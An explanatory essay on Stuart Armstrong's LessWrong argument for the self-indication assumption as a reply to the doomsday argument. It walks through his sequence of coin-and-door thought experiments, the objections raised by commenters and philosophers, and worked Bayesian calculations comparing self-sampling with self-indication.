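# Stuart Armstrong's "Avoiding doomsday" argument for the self-indication assumption

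## The doomsday argument and two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

According to the doomsday argument, humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Its premise is a person's own place in the order of human births. If humanity has a long and crowded future, people alive today are among the very first humans, which would be surprising, whereas their position is unremarkable if humanity ends soon. In 2009 Stuart Armstrong posted a reply on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality. The reply is a chain of six short cases about people in rooms with coloured doors, and it leads to the self-indication assumption, a principle under which an early birth gives no extra reason to expect extinction. The doomsday argument rests on a competing principle, the self-sampling assumption.

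### The argument in numbers

Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion humans will ever live, and that everything you know about wars, pandemics and asteroids leaves the two totals equally likely. Your credence in each (the probability you assign to it) is then one half. Suppose you then learn that you are roughly the 100 billionth human. If you think of yourself as a random draw from all humans who will ever live, your chance of having that birth rank is one in 100 billion on the smaller total and one in 100 trillion on the larger. Your rank is therefore a thousand times more probable on the smaller total. By Bayes's theorem, you multiply your starting odds by that ratio, so even odds become 1000 to 1 and your credence in the smaller total rises from 50% to about 99.9%.

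The figures are round, and a total of exactly 100 billion is out of date, since the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have already been born. This doesn't affect the argument. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, uses the same two totals with a birth rank of 50 billion and also gets 0.999, because the result doesn't depend on the particular rank as long as that rank exists on both hypotheses.

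The calculation shifts a prior probability, so the result depends on the starting estimate. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), starts with an optimist who gives a 5% probability to a total of 200 billion humans and 95% to 200 trillion. The calculation raises the 5% to 98%. Had the optimist started at one in a million, the result would have been about one in a thousand. The philosopher John Leslie, who published the first clear statement of the argument in 1989, stressed that it does not prove doom is near.

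The astrophysicist Brandon Carter found the idea first but did not publish it, and Leslie heard of it second-hand. Another astrophysicist, Richard Gott, published a cruder version in *Nature* in 1993. Gott assumed that the present is a random point in the sequence of all human births. With 60 billion births so far, this gives 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more will follow. Armstrong's post opens with a similar argument (two thirds of all humans are in the last two thirds, so we probably are too). In his chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), Bostrom faults Gott for leaving out prior probabilities. Leslie's Bayesian version, which is the relevant one here, includes them.

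Even so, the 99.9% figure depends heavily on considering only two totals. Schwarz instead spreads the prior evenly over every total from 1 to 10^100. Each total then loses credence in proportion to its size, so 100 billion is still a thousand times as probable as 100 trillion. But there are vastly more large totals than small ones, so you are more likely to be in the first half of all humans than in the second. He adds that we know much more than our birth rank, including that the population has been growing. Although the 99.9% figure is fragile, the direction of the shift is robust. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, showed that weighting each total by one over its size lowers the expected number of humans whenever the prior leaves more than one total open (and the expectations are finite).

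### Self-sampling and the reference class

The step that produces the shift is the one where you treat yourself as a random draw. Bostrom named it the self-sampling assumption, or SSA: reason as if you were a random member of your reference class among the observers who actually exist. The reference class is simply the set of observers from which the rule draws you. As a formula, for a hypothesis h:

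credence in h ∝ P(h) × n/N

Here P(h) is the prior probability of h, N is the size of the reference class if h is true, and n is the number of observers who would then have the same evidence as you. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so you get the probabilities by working out the right-hand side for each hypothesis and then rescaling the results to add up to one.

Hardly anyone objects in easy cases. Bostrom describes a dungeon with a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in cells painted red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of her cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. This holds whether a lottery put her there or she has been there since the beginning of the universe, because she only needs to be uncertain which prisoner she is. Disagreement starts when the number of people itself depends on which hypothesis is true.

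It is also unclear who belongs in the reference class. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, pointed out that it cannot include oak trees, since you could not have turned out to be an oak. You also cannot define it by reference to yourself, say as everyone born on or after the day you were born, and then be surprised by how early you come in it. Many possible classes remain, and the answer can depend on which you choose. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Ken Olum (2000) has God toss a fair coin. On heads God creates ten humans, and on tails he creates the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, SSA makes heads about 99% likely, because on tails only 1% of the class would be human. If they do not belong, heads stays at 50%. Olum found it odd that you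 should have to settle the intellectual capacity of chimpanzees when you already know that you are not one.

The doomsday argument has the same problem. If our distant descendants have changed so much that they fall outside the reference class, a future with trillions of them no longer makes our position early, and the argument does not raise the probability of early extinction.

### Self-indication

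Under the self-indication assumption, or SIA, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The formula is shorter:

credence in h ∝ P(h) × n

While you know nothing about which observer you are, n counts all of them, so a hypothesis with twice the population gets twice the weight. As you learn more, n counts only the observers who fit what you have learned. You can also derive this rule by multiplying each hypothesis's SSA weight by its population N, which gives P(h) × N × n/N. N cancels, so the choice of reference class doesn't matter, provided the class includes everyone in your situation. In the chimpanzee case, ten humans occupy the first ten rooms whichever way the coin lands, so heads stays at 50% whether or not the reference class includes chimpanzees.

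An example from Bostrom's chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002) helps show the effect of SIA's bonus for larger numbers of people. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room. On heads it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are one of these men. While the room is dark, SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2. SIA gives it 1/3, because heads would have produced twice as many people. When the lights come on and you see that your beard is black, the probability of tails rises to 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA.

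So each rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 either before or after you learn the colour of your beard, but not both. Bostrom shows that answering 1/2 both times is incoherent. A white beard would prove that the coin fell heads and so raise your credence in heads, which means that the only other possible discovery, a black beard, must lower it. Anyone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 after seeing a black beard must therefore have given it more than 1/2 before.

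### How the shift cancels

The doomsday argument has the same structure with larger numbers. The table gives the relative weight of the two futures at each stage, starting from equal priors.

| Stage | 100 billion humans | 100 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 1 |
| SSA, once you know your birth rank | 1000 | 1 |
| SIA, before you know your birth rank | 1 | 1000 |
| SIA, once you know your birth rank | 1 | 1 |

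The last line also follows directly from the SIA formula. Exactly one person is the 100 billionth human whether the future is short or long, so n is 1 on both hypotheses and the prior odds don't change. If you started at 5% for the short future, you would stay at 5%.

One reader of Armstrong's post accepted SIA but could not see how it countered the doomsday argument. The reader imagined two universes, identical up to the present, one ending in 2010 after a hundred billion people and the other in 3010 after a hundred trillion. A random observer is a thousand times likelier to live in the second, but we already know that we live in the period the two universes share. That observation is correct, and it answers the reader's question. SIA raises the odds of the long future, and learning that you live so early lowers them by the same factor, so for a person who knows the date, the long future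 has no net advantage. The doomsday argument lowers the odds for living early without first raising them.

Another commenter illustrated the point with eggs. One box holds ten eggs numbered 1 to 10, and another holds a thousand numbered 1 to 1000. If you tip them all onto the floor and pick up EGG 3, it is just as likely to have come from the big box as from the small one, since each box had one egg with that label. If you instead toss a coin to choose a box and draw EGG 3 from that box alone, it is 100 times as likely to have come from the small box as from the big one. The urn examples that writers use to introduce the doomsday argument follow this second procedure. Both calculations are correct for their own procedure, and the dispute is over which procedure resembles finding oneself alive.

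All 1,010 eggs really are on the floor, whereas only one of the two human futures will happen, so the eggs do not settle that disagreement. The two camps agree when both populations are real. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of the same book, Bostrom supposes that we know of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. Most observers then live in large civilisations, which makes it likely that ours is large. Our early birth rank cancels this effect, so SSA alone returns us to the ordinary estimate of our prospects. SIA counts merely possible people in the same way, and Olum defends SIA in these terms.

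### Where the cancellation came from

Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, seems to have had the idea first, in 1992. Bostrom credits him with it in an annotated reading list, Anthropic Preprint Archive's *The Doomsday Argument*, but notes that Dieks explained it unclearly and did not calculate that the cancellation is exact. In *Reasoning about the future* (2007), Dieks argued that our ordinary probability judgements already reflect our place in history, so correcting them further for the fact that we live now would be a mistake.

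The calculation came from Kopf, Krtouš and Page, three physicists at the University of Alberta, and it covers any number of hypotheses. They distinguished two priors that are easy to confuse. The first, P₀(N), is the probability that a human history contains N people. The second is the probability that you exist in a history of N people, which they took to be proportional to N × P₀(N). Your chance of having any particular birth rank in such a history is 1/N. Multiplying the second prior by this chance cancels the N, so the result is proportional to P₀(N) for every total at or above your birth rank. Their illustration, an earlier version of the egg example, has two roads, one with many more houses than the other. A house picked at random from all of them turns out to be the fifth from the north end of its road. Each road has one fifth house, so after learning this, the two roads are equally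 likely.

Someone who accepts the doomsday argument can reply that her prior was already about the history she is in, in which case the correction for being early still applies. Kopf and colleagues claimed only that the doomsday step is unnecessary for someone who starts from P₀(N), which they thought was the more basic of the two priors.

Bostrom named the principle the "self-indication axiom" in 1996 but did not advocate it. "Axiom" was later changed to "assumption". Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock independently found the cancellation in 1999, and Olum adopted SIA the following year as the right response to the doomsday argument.

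### A reason apart from doomsday

This arithmetic does not show that SIA is true. Bostrom called it "unabashedly question-begging" to use SIA against an unwelcome conclusion if the only reason to accept SIA is that it avoids that conclusion. He also thought that SIA had bad consequences wherever people do not know their birth rank and nothing cancels the extra weight it gives to larger populations. Leslie objected that more people means more chances to be born only if somebody was waiting for a chance, and he thought it wrong to treat ourselves as former "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied".

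Olum tried to supply independent reasons for the self-indication assumption. He imagined an experimenter who takes people at random from a huge pool of volunteers, ten if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If you find that she has taken you, tails is about 99% likely. If she had guaranteed you a place beforehand, you would learn nothing about the coin from being taken. Olum thought that creation resembles the random selection, because everyone selected can reason the same way, whereas at most ten people can be guaranteed a place however the coin lands.

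Another of his arguments concerns a jump in the credence SSA gives to heads. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates a smaller number. If heads creates nobody, you can be certain of tails, since you exist. If heads creates one person, SSA puts heads at one half, and creating more people doesn't change that. Under SIA, the credence in heads falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people heads would create falls to zero. The jump is awkward for SSA, though a defender can answer that the difference between no observers and one is exactly what you learn from existing. Also, the volunteers in the pool all exist before the coin toss, and Leslie denied that this is true of people who are never born.

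Armstrong regarded SIA as essentially the only consistent basic rebuttal to the doomsday argument, so he needed a reason to accept it that would persuade someone who had never heard of the argument.

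## The six cases, and the step from the last one to a general rule

Armstrong argues for SIA in small steps. He starts from a case where nearly everyone gives the same answer, changes one detail at a time, and asks after each change whether it should alter the answer. If none of the changes should, the last case has the same answer as the first, and that is the answer SIA gives for the last case.

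### From a hundred people to one or ninety-nine

In case A, an experimenter creates a hundred people in a hundred rooms. The door of room 1 is red on the outside and the other 99 doors are blue. You wake in one of the rooms knowing all this. Armstrong says your credence that your door is blue should certainly be 99%.

Case A is the Dungeon from *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* with different numbers. Bostrom considers raising the share of blue cells in steps from 90% to 99%, so case A is close to a variant he had already endorsed. He also uses bets to defend a 90% credence in blue in the original dungeon. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90% of them win. This success rate alone doesn't justify a 90% credence, because prisoners who were certain of blue would win just as often. But they would also bet on blue at any odds, so a clever bookmaker could guarantee that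 they lose money as a group. If all the prisoners have the same credence, only 90% protects the group from a guaranteed loss. In case A the figure is 99%. If each of the hundred people buys a 99-cent ticket that pays $1 if their door is blue, the group spends $99 and gets $99 back.

SSA and SIA give the same answer in case A because a hundred people exist for certain. Bostrom uses the Dungeon to argue for SSA, so Armstrong begins from a case his opponents accept.

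Case B starts in the same way. An hour after you wake, the experimenter announces that he will toss a coin. On heads he will kill the person behind the red door, and on tails he will kill the 99 people behind blue doors. A few minutes later he announces that whoever was to die is dead. You are still alive. Before the toss, there were four possibilities:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Your door is blue (0.99) | 0.495, you live | 0.495, you die |
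| Your door is red (0.01) | 0.005, you die | 0.005, you live |

The two outcomes in which you live add up to 0.5, and a blue door accounts for 0.495 of that. By Bayes's theorem,

P(blue given that you live) = 0.99 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.99

The halves cancel because the coin gives you the same chance of survival behind either colour of door. Your survival is therefore no evidence about your door's colour, which is why Armstrong keeps the 99%. From case B onwards, "my door is blue" and "the coin fell heads" are equivalent for anyone left alive, so a survivor has the same credence in both. Here, learning that you survived raises your credence in heads from 50% to 99%. One reader found this odd, though not obviously wrong.

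The only change in case C is that the experimenter tosses the coin before he creates anyone. The killing still happens later. You don't know the result of the toss in either case, and the four figures in the table stay the same.

In case D you learn the rules only after the killing, so the people who die never hear them. By the end you know everything that a survivor in case C knows: you were one of a hundred people, each had a 50% chance of living, and you lived. You learned this in a different order, but Armstrong sees no reason why the order should matter.

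Some readers saw a difference between cases C and D, because in D only survivors are ever in a position to wonder about their doors, whereas in C everybody is. Armstrong responded by adding two cases between them. C' is the same as D, except that before the experimenter kills people, he explains the situation to them, so everyone hears the rules at some point, as in C. C'' is the same as C', except that he first tells these people that they will die and then explains the rules. In the comments, Armstrong specifies that the survivors also learn their fate before they hear the rules.

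Because of the extra announcement in C'', everyone thinking about the rules already knows whether she will live, so as a survivor you know you are not one of the victims. C'' then differs from D only in whether the victims heard an explanation before they died. If that is irrelevant to the colour of your own door, the 99% probability also holds in D.

Case E is the same as C, except that the victims are killed before they wake up, so they have bodies but no experiences. In case F the experimenter doesn't create them at all. Heads produces 99 people behind blue doors, and tails produces one person behind a red door. The coin is still fair, and you wake up in a room and face the same question as before. Armstrong told one commenter that he used to be convinced by the usual objection about people who never exist, but that he could no longer see how F differed from E, or E from the cases before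 it.

| Case | Coin toss | People who lose the toss | Who hears the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | All 100 |
| B | After everyone wakes | Die after waking | All 100 |
| C | Before anyone exists | Die after waking | All 100 |
| C' | Before anyone exists | Die after waking | All 100, the victims just before death |
| C'' | Before anyone exists | Die after waking | As in C', but the victims first learn that they will die |
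| D | Before anyone exists | Die after waking | Survivors only |
| E | Before anyone exists | Die before waking | Survivors only |
| F | Before anyone exists | Never exist | Everyone who exists |

Anyone who answers 99% in case A and 50% in case F has to say where between them the answer changes, and defenders of SSA have proposed several places.

### Why 99% in case F is self-indication

In case F a fair coin decides between a world with 99 people and a world with one, so each world starts with a probability of one half. If you wake up and assign a 99% probability to being behind a blue door, you also assign 99% to being in the larger world. Learning only that you exist has then multiplied the odds of the larger world by 99, the ratio of the two populations. The SIA formula, prior times number of observers, gives the same odds, 1/2 × 99 to 1/2 × 1.

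The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With b blue doors and r red ones, the answer in case A is b/(b + r), and if the chain holds, the odds between the two worlds in F are b to r. The coin doesn't need to be fair either. Suppose it lands heads once in a hundred tosses. Survival in case B is then evidence about your door, because people behind blue doors usually die. The probability of having a blue door and surviving is 0.99 × 0.01, and for a red door it is 0.01 × 0.99, so your credence in blue falls to 50%. SIA gives the same result in case F, since 0.01 × 99 equals 0.99 × 1. So if the steps are sound, the chain yields the full SIA formula whenever a random process with known probabilities determines which of two populations exists.

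One reader complained that Bostrom's wording of SIA, under which you should favour populous hypotheses "other things equal", was advice and couldn't be proved until someone made that phrase precise. The biased coin helps make the phrase precise. Other things are equal when the prior probabilities are equal, and when they are not, the formula shows how much the priors count.

Case F resembles Bostrom's machine that creates men with black or white beards, except that seeing the outside of your door in F would tell you how the coin landed, while having a black beard would not. F corresponds to the stage of the doomsday calculation at which you don't yet know your birth rank. To add a rank, suppose the experimenter leaves a numbered card in each occupied room, counting up from 1, and you find card 1. Exactly one person finds that card whether the coin lands heads or tails, so your credence in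 heads drops from 99% to 50%, the chance you would have given it before the experiment. The last two rows of the doomsday table follow the same pattern. This is how a rule that favours large populations can lead to Armstrong's modest conclusion that humanity is no more likely to vanish than the objective factors indicate.

Armstrong changed his wording of the principle after comments from a reader called SilasBarta. He first wrote that universes with many observers are more likely than universes with few. He corrected this to say that, since you exist, your universe is more likely to contain many observers. The first wording could suggest that populous universes are more common, which SIA does not imply. In F, the coin produces 99 people half the time, whether or not one accepts SIA.

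### Whether a coin toss can stand in for a universe

Someone can accept 99% in case F and still reject SIA as a general rule. One commenter pointed out that the coin toss in F is a real process that could have gone the other way, whereas no such process decided which of all the possible universes would exist. The commenter suggested that one could consistently apply self-indication only to "historically possible" outcomes, meaning those that depend on an actual chance event.

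Even this restricted principle would counter much of the doomsday argument. Whether humanity dies out soon depends partly on wars, accidents and asteroid impacts that may or may not happen, and these are historically possible in the commenter's sense. The restriction matters when the uncertainty is about something already fixed, such as a law of nature that makes advanced civilisations short-lived.

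Armstrong replied with a further case, G. You learn only that one of two universes came about and that each would have contained some number of copies of you, so you give each universe 50%. Then you learn the two numbers and update. Suppose you answer 99% in F but stay at 50% in G. If you then learn that the 50% came from a coin toss, and was not just your own guess, you have to jump to 99%, even though the coin toss gives the two universes the same even odds you had already given them. Armstrong thought this position odd and concluded that G must get the same answer as F.

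The commenter didn't find it so odd, because knowing that a coin is fair is different from knowing nothing about its bias, and even Bayesians want some way to mark the difference. If a coin you know is fair lands heads ten times in a row, you still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. If you began in ignorance, you start to suspect a bias. (If you started with every degree of bias equally likely, your credence in an eleventh head would be 11/12.) Another participant answered that even a fair coin's 50% only reflects our ignorance of how the coin was thrown, and that nobody in the scenario sees a series of tosses to learn from.

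That answer is right about the arithmetic. If the coin in F may be biased, but you have no reason to suspect one side more than the other, SIA multiplies the average chance of heads by 99 and the average chance of tails by 1. Both averages are 1/2, so the odds on heads are still 99 to 1. The difference between chance and ignorance shows up over repeated tosses, and F has only one toss.

A known chance is also, if anything, the harder case for SIA. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* discusses the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which holds that your credence in an event should equal its objective chance, if you know it, unless you have other relevant information. In F you know that heads had a chance of 1/2. Anyone who still says 99% already treats her own existence as information strong enough to override a known chance, and it is hard to see why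 the same information couldn't change a guess.

But case G extends the answer from F to a wider range of cases, whichever answer that is, so it gives no new reason to someone who wasn't already persuaded about F. If you don't think your existence is evidence for the larger world when the choice between worlds is made by a coin toss, learning the numbers in G changes nothing, and you answer 50% both times.

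### Where the starting probabilities come from

A commenter called cousin_it raised a different worry. If the coin is biased, the odds in F are no longer 99 to 1, so the argument seems to need a uniform prior, which treats all possible universes as equally probable. Cousin_it did not see what would justify assuming this about the real world, or even what the assumption would mean.

The reply pointed to Armstrong's wording in the post, which described SIA as treating yourself as a random draw from the possible observers, weighted by the probability that each one exists. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin up to twice. Heads on the first toss produces a universe with one observer. Tails then heads produces two observers, and two tails produce four.

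| Tosses | Prior | Observers | Prior × observers | Credence under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The priors are unequal and SIA handles them without difficulty, so it does not assume a uniform prior.

Cousin_it's second question, what the prior should be when there are no coins, is harder. Another commenter proposed the maximum-entropy prior, which builds in the least information and gives equal probabilities to a finite list of options. But possible universes may differ continuously, for instance in the value of a physical constant, and then "equal probabilities" depends on how you describe the options. Cousin_it's example was the share of voters who chose an unknown candidate. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that it is below one half is 1/2. If you instead spread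 your credence evenly over the square of the share, the chance is 1/4, because a share below one half has a square below one quarter. So two priors that are both meant to express complete ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a rule from statistics, gives consistent answers under such changes of description, but cousin_it doubted that it settled the question.

*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) deals with cosmological theories that predict a set of possible universes, each with its own probability and generally with a different number of observers. Such a theory provides the priors for these universes, as the two tosses do in the earlier cases, but you still need a prior for the theory itself against its rivals.

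The difficulty is real, but it also applies to SSA, because anyone who reasons about a continuous range of universes needs a prior over them. As the other commenter in this exchange said, SIA is a rule for updating on your existence, even if you don't know which prior to start from. The reply to the doomsday argument needs only prior odds between a short and a long human future, which come from ordinary evidence about extinction risks.

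### Copies outside the rooms

A third commenter accepted the 99% but doubted that it had anything to do with the number of observers in the universe. Suppose the experimenter tosses a second coin, and on heads creates 10^10 extra copies of you outside the rooms, who have lived the same life as you up to the last second. The experimenter tells you how the second coin fell, and you can see that you are in a room. The extra copies multiply the population by at least a hundred million, but they don't change how you should bet on the colour of your door.

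SIA gives the same answer. Suppose the second coin landed heads, so the outsiders exist whichever way the first coin landed. The table shows the relative weights of heads and tails for the first coin.

| Stage | Heads: 99 people in rooms | Tails: 1 person in a room |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 1 |
| SIA, before you know where you are | 10,000,000,099 | 10,000,000,001 |
| SIA, once you know you are in a room | 99 | 1 |

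Before you look around, you are almost certainly an outsider, and the first coin is almost equally likely to have landed heads or tails. Finding yourself in a room is almost exactly 99 times as probable on heads as on tails, and multiplying the weights by the exact chances gives 99 to 1. If the second coin had landed tails, the weights would have been 99 to 1 from the start. The outsiders are ruled out because they don't fit what you now know.

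The commenter also offered a version in which cats live in some of the blue rooms, along with the 99 people, and share the people's fate. You are still 99% confident of a blue door, so you probably live in a universe with cats. The commenter called this the "Feline Indication Argument". The conclusion is correct, given the experimenter's rules, but the cats don't affect the probability. If you keep the cats but remove 98 of the 99 people, one person exists on heads and one on tails, so SIA gives 50%.

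The copies were meant to defend the doomsday argument. The commenter reasoned that SIA favours only larger numbers of people you might be, and that you could hardly mistake yourself for somebody from another era. Someone who woke up in Leonardo da Vinci's life, for example, would soon notice something was wrong. On this reasoning, SIA does not make a future full of people unlike you more probable, while your early place among all humans is still evidence against a long future.

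This uses two different groups of people in one calculation. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* states a rule for the narrow group, which is to make predictions as if you were a random draw from the observer-moments (short stretches of one observer's experience) that share your subjective state. If only people in your exact situation count, there is one of you in the short future and one in the long future. The long future then gets no bonus, but it gets no penalty either, because you are no longer early in the group. If all humans count, the bonus for the long future and the penalty for living so early cancel, as before. The doomsday shift returns only if you leave out the other humans when calculating the bonus but include them when calculating how early you are.

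## Where a defender of self-sampling can stop the chain

SSA gives 99% in case A and, if nobody exists outside the rooms, 50% in case F. It weights each outcome of the coin by n/N, the share of the reference class that has your evidence. In F everyone who exists has the same evidence, so the share is 1 on both heads (99/99) and tails (1/1), and the odds stay even. The answer therefore drops somewhere between A and F, and where it drops depends on whom you include in the reference class.

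| Reference class | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone created | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Everyone who ever wakes | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone who ever learns the rules | 99% | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Observer-moments after any killing | 99% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These figures come from applying the SSA formula to each case, not from Armstrong or his critics. In case D, if everyone who ever wakes counts, the reference class has 100 members however the coin lands. On heads 99 of them survive and on tails one does, so the weights are 99/100 and 1/100, and the probability of heads is 99%. If only people who learn the rules count, the victims drop out of the class, the weights become 99/99 and 1/1, and the probability of heads is 50%.

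### Case B: whether survival is evidence

In the comments on Armstrong's post, *Avoiding doomsday*, one reader rejected the argument at case B. This reader agreed that before the killing you have a 1% chance of having a red door. Afterwards, a red door is certain if the coin fell tails and impossible if it fell heads. Because the coin is fair, the reader averaged the two and put the chance of a red door at 50%. On this view, the killing gives you information and also changes how many observers there are and what share of them have blue doors. The reader limited this claim to a single run of the experiment, with no other observers anywhere.

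A commenter called Academician replied that the average uses an out-of-date credence for the coin, since your survival has already raised your credence in heads from 50% to 99%. The objector answered that Bayes's theorem works for someone who wonders, before the killing, what colour her door will be if she survives, but not for someone who has already survived.

That concession weakens the defender's position. Suppose you write before the toss, "If I survive, my door is 99% likely to be blue." If you then survive and learn nothing else, you have no reason to change the 99%, because you are in exactly the situation you wrote about.

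Another participant compared two ways of filming the experiment. If a camera follows one of the hundred people from the start and she survives, her door is 99% likely to be blue. If filming starts after the killing, with someone picked from the survivors, that person's door is red half the time. The participant thought both sides could accept both numbers and disagreed only about which film matched case B. But in B you remember the hour before the killing, so you are in the position of the person filmed from the start.

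In a later post, *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong asks whether our having survived the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. He says it is, because the question is how probable a safe Cold War is given that we survived, and survival was more likely if it was safe. Five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference got this wrong. Survival looks uninformative because anyone who discusses the question has survived, however dangerous the Cold War was.

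A commenter on that post responded to the objection that nobody asks the dead by describing a game show with a safe challenge, which half of contestants pass, and a dangerous one, which a third pass. If six people face each challenge, the expected result is that three pass the safe one and two pass the dangerous one. Someone who passes without knowing which challenge they faced should therefore be 60% confident that it was the safe one, whether or not anyone interviews the losers.

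Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, illustrates this with the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that in 1962 your average estimate of the risk was 1% a year. If you were very unsure of that figure, 62 years without a nuclear war lower it to about 0.64%, but if you were nearly certain of it, only to about 0.99%. The size of the change depends on how firm the prior was, and it doesn't matter that you might not have been around to see a different result. In case B, survival doesn't change your certainty that the coin is fair, but it is evidence about how the coin landed, which you were unsure of.

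### Counting moments instead of lives

The objector at B also made a subtler argument that counts observer-moments instead of people. If you could have been a moment either before or after the killing, finding yourself after it favours the outcome with more survivors. The objector pointed out that this effect disappears when the time before the killing is very short compared with the time after it.

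The comment gives no formula, but you can work one out from SSA. Let everyone live for a time a between waking and the killing, and let the survivors live for a further time b. On heads the total observer time is 100a + 99b, of which 99b comes after the killing. On tails the total is 100a + b, of which b comes after. Dividing one share by the other gives

odds of blue = 99(100a + b) / (100a + 99b)

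If a equals b, the odds are about 50 to 1, or 98%. If the survivors live on for a hundred times as long as they had already lived, the odds are only about 2 to 1. As a shrinks towards zero, the odds approach 1 to 1.

So a defender of SSA who counts moments doesn't have to name a single step where the answer changes. The answer falls gradually from 99% as the victims' waking lives get shorter, and reaches 50% in case E, where they have no waking lives. I find this the neatest reply to Armstrong's challenge, but it has a strange consequence earlier in the experiment.

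In case B you wake an hour before the experimenter tosses the coin. During that hour, the same reasoning gives heads odds of (100a + b) to (100a + 99b), because heads would add many later moments and make your early one less typical. If a equals b, you should be only about 34% confident that an untossed fair coin will land heads. As a shrinks towards zero, that falls to 1%. The survivor's even odds come from multiplying odds of 99 to 1 for a blue door by odds of 1 to 99 for heads. The odds for heads rest on a small-scale doomsday argument, so anyone who rejects the doomsday argument can hardly use them to defend the even odds.

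In the doctoral thesis *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) gives a starker example. You wake in a red jacket, and God tells you that he will toss a fair coin to decide whether to create a million more people, all in blue jackets, or nobody. If those people would belong to your reference class, SSA makes you almost certain that he will create nobody. Carlsmith counts this heavily against SSA.

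You can avoid the odd prediction by comparing yourself only with moments before the killing while you wait, and only with moments after it once you have survived (the last row of the table). But then your reference class changes as you learn things, and Carlsmith objects to a similar move by Bostrom. Suppose God creates a million people whichever way a coin lands. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails only one does. If you see that your jacket is red, you should be very confident of heads. But if your reference class contains only people who know they have red jackets, everyone in it has the same evidence as you on either outcome, so you stay at 50%. Using a class that narrow blocks the doomsday argument, but it also makes you ignore ordinary evidence.

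### Case D: who learns the rules

The reader who stopped at D had a simple principle: treat yourself as a random pick from the people who are told the rules. In D, only survivors are told the rules, so it is equally likely that everyone who knows them is behind a blue door or that the only person who knows them is behind the red door.

Someone asked this reader about a version of B or C in which you alone hear the rules. The reader replied that it depends on how the experimenter chose you. You should say 99% if he picked you at random from all hundred people, and so could have picked someone who was going to die, but 50% if he deliberately picked a survivor.

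How the experimenter chooses people can matter, but in D he tells every survivor, and the coin favoured neither colour of door. You were also awake before he explained anything, in the same position as the people who were about to die. To get 50%, you have to say that you could not have been one of them. Armstrong replied that you could have been, but you wouldn't have found out.

He also imagined an absent-minded executioner who can't remember whether he explained the rules to the victims before killing them. The reader's principle makes your credence that your door is blue 99% if he explained them and 50% if he didn't, although the victims are dead and you know you are not one of them. Armstrong then added a trillion people who hear the rules and die however the coin lands. The reader's principle now gives 50% at first, but almost exactly 99% once you learn that you are not one of the trillion.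 Adding people whose fate doesn't depend on the coin has therefore brought the answer very close to Armstrong's.

The reader accepted these results, and they are consistent with each other. They show that the principle makes a lot depend on conversations with other people.

### Cases E and F: evidence that nobody could have lacked

In E the victims die before they wake, and in F they never exist. One commenter argued that here, unlike in B to D, you cannot learn anything from being alive. When an observation is evidence, you could normally have observed something else instead. Nobody in E or F could have observed that she had failed to wake, so the probability for the coin should stay at 50%. The commenter later withdrew the objection and wrote that the right answer was 99% in every case.

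The objection still deserves an answer because others shared it, but as stated it rules out too much. Someone killed in case B doesn't observe her own death either, yet surviving that case is evidence. A defender of SSA therefore needs the narrower claim that you could have died in B but could not have failed to exist in F.

A common objection to that claim is that it can't be true of everyone who makes it. If the coin falls heads in F, 99 people each reason that they would also have existed on tails, but only one of them could have. The defender can answer that "if" is ambiguous. You would probably not have existed if the coin *had* fallen tails, but if it *did* fall tails, then you are the person it produced, because you do exist.

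That answer is fair, but it applies equally to B. If the coin fell tails in B, you are the survivor behind the red door, because you are alive. Survival is informative in B because you were around earlier, when you didn't know whether you would live. So the defender has to hold that existence could be evidence only if you had been waiting beforehand to find out whether you would exist.

Some later discussion on LessWrong goes further and questions whether being created is like a random draw at all. If someone gasses a hundred people and shuffles them into numbered rooms, each has a 1% chance of waking in room 1, but there is no shuffle if a machine creates one person in each room. Taken strictly, this doubt also threatens the 99% in case A, and so SSA as well as SIA. But Bostrom's betting argument for the Dungeon doesn't need a shuffle, so there is still a reason to say 99% in case A.

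### Outsiders

The 50% in case F assumes that the reference class contains nobody outside the rooms. Suppose instead that it contains M outsiders, who exist however the coin lands. The share of the class in your position is then 99/(99 + M) on heads and 1/(1 + M) on tails, which gives

odds of blue = 99(1 + M) / (99 + M)

| Outsiders | SSA's answer in case F |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 91% |
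| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 99% |

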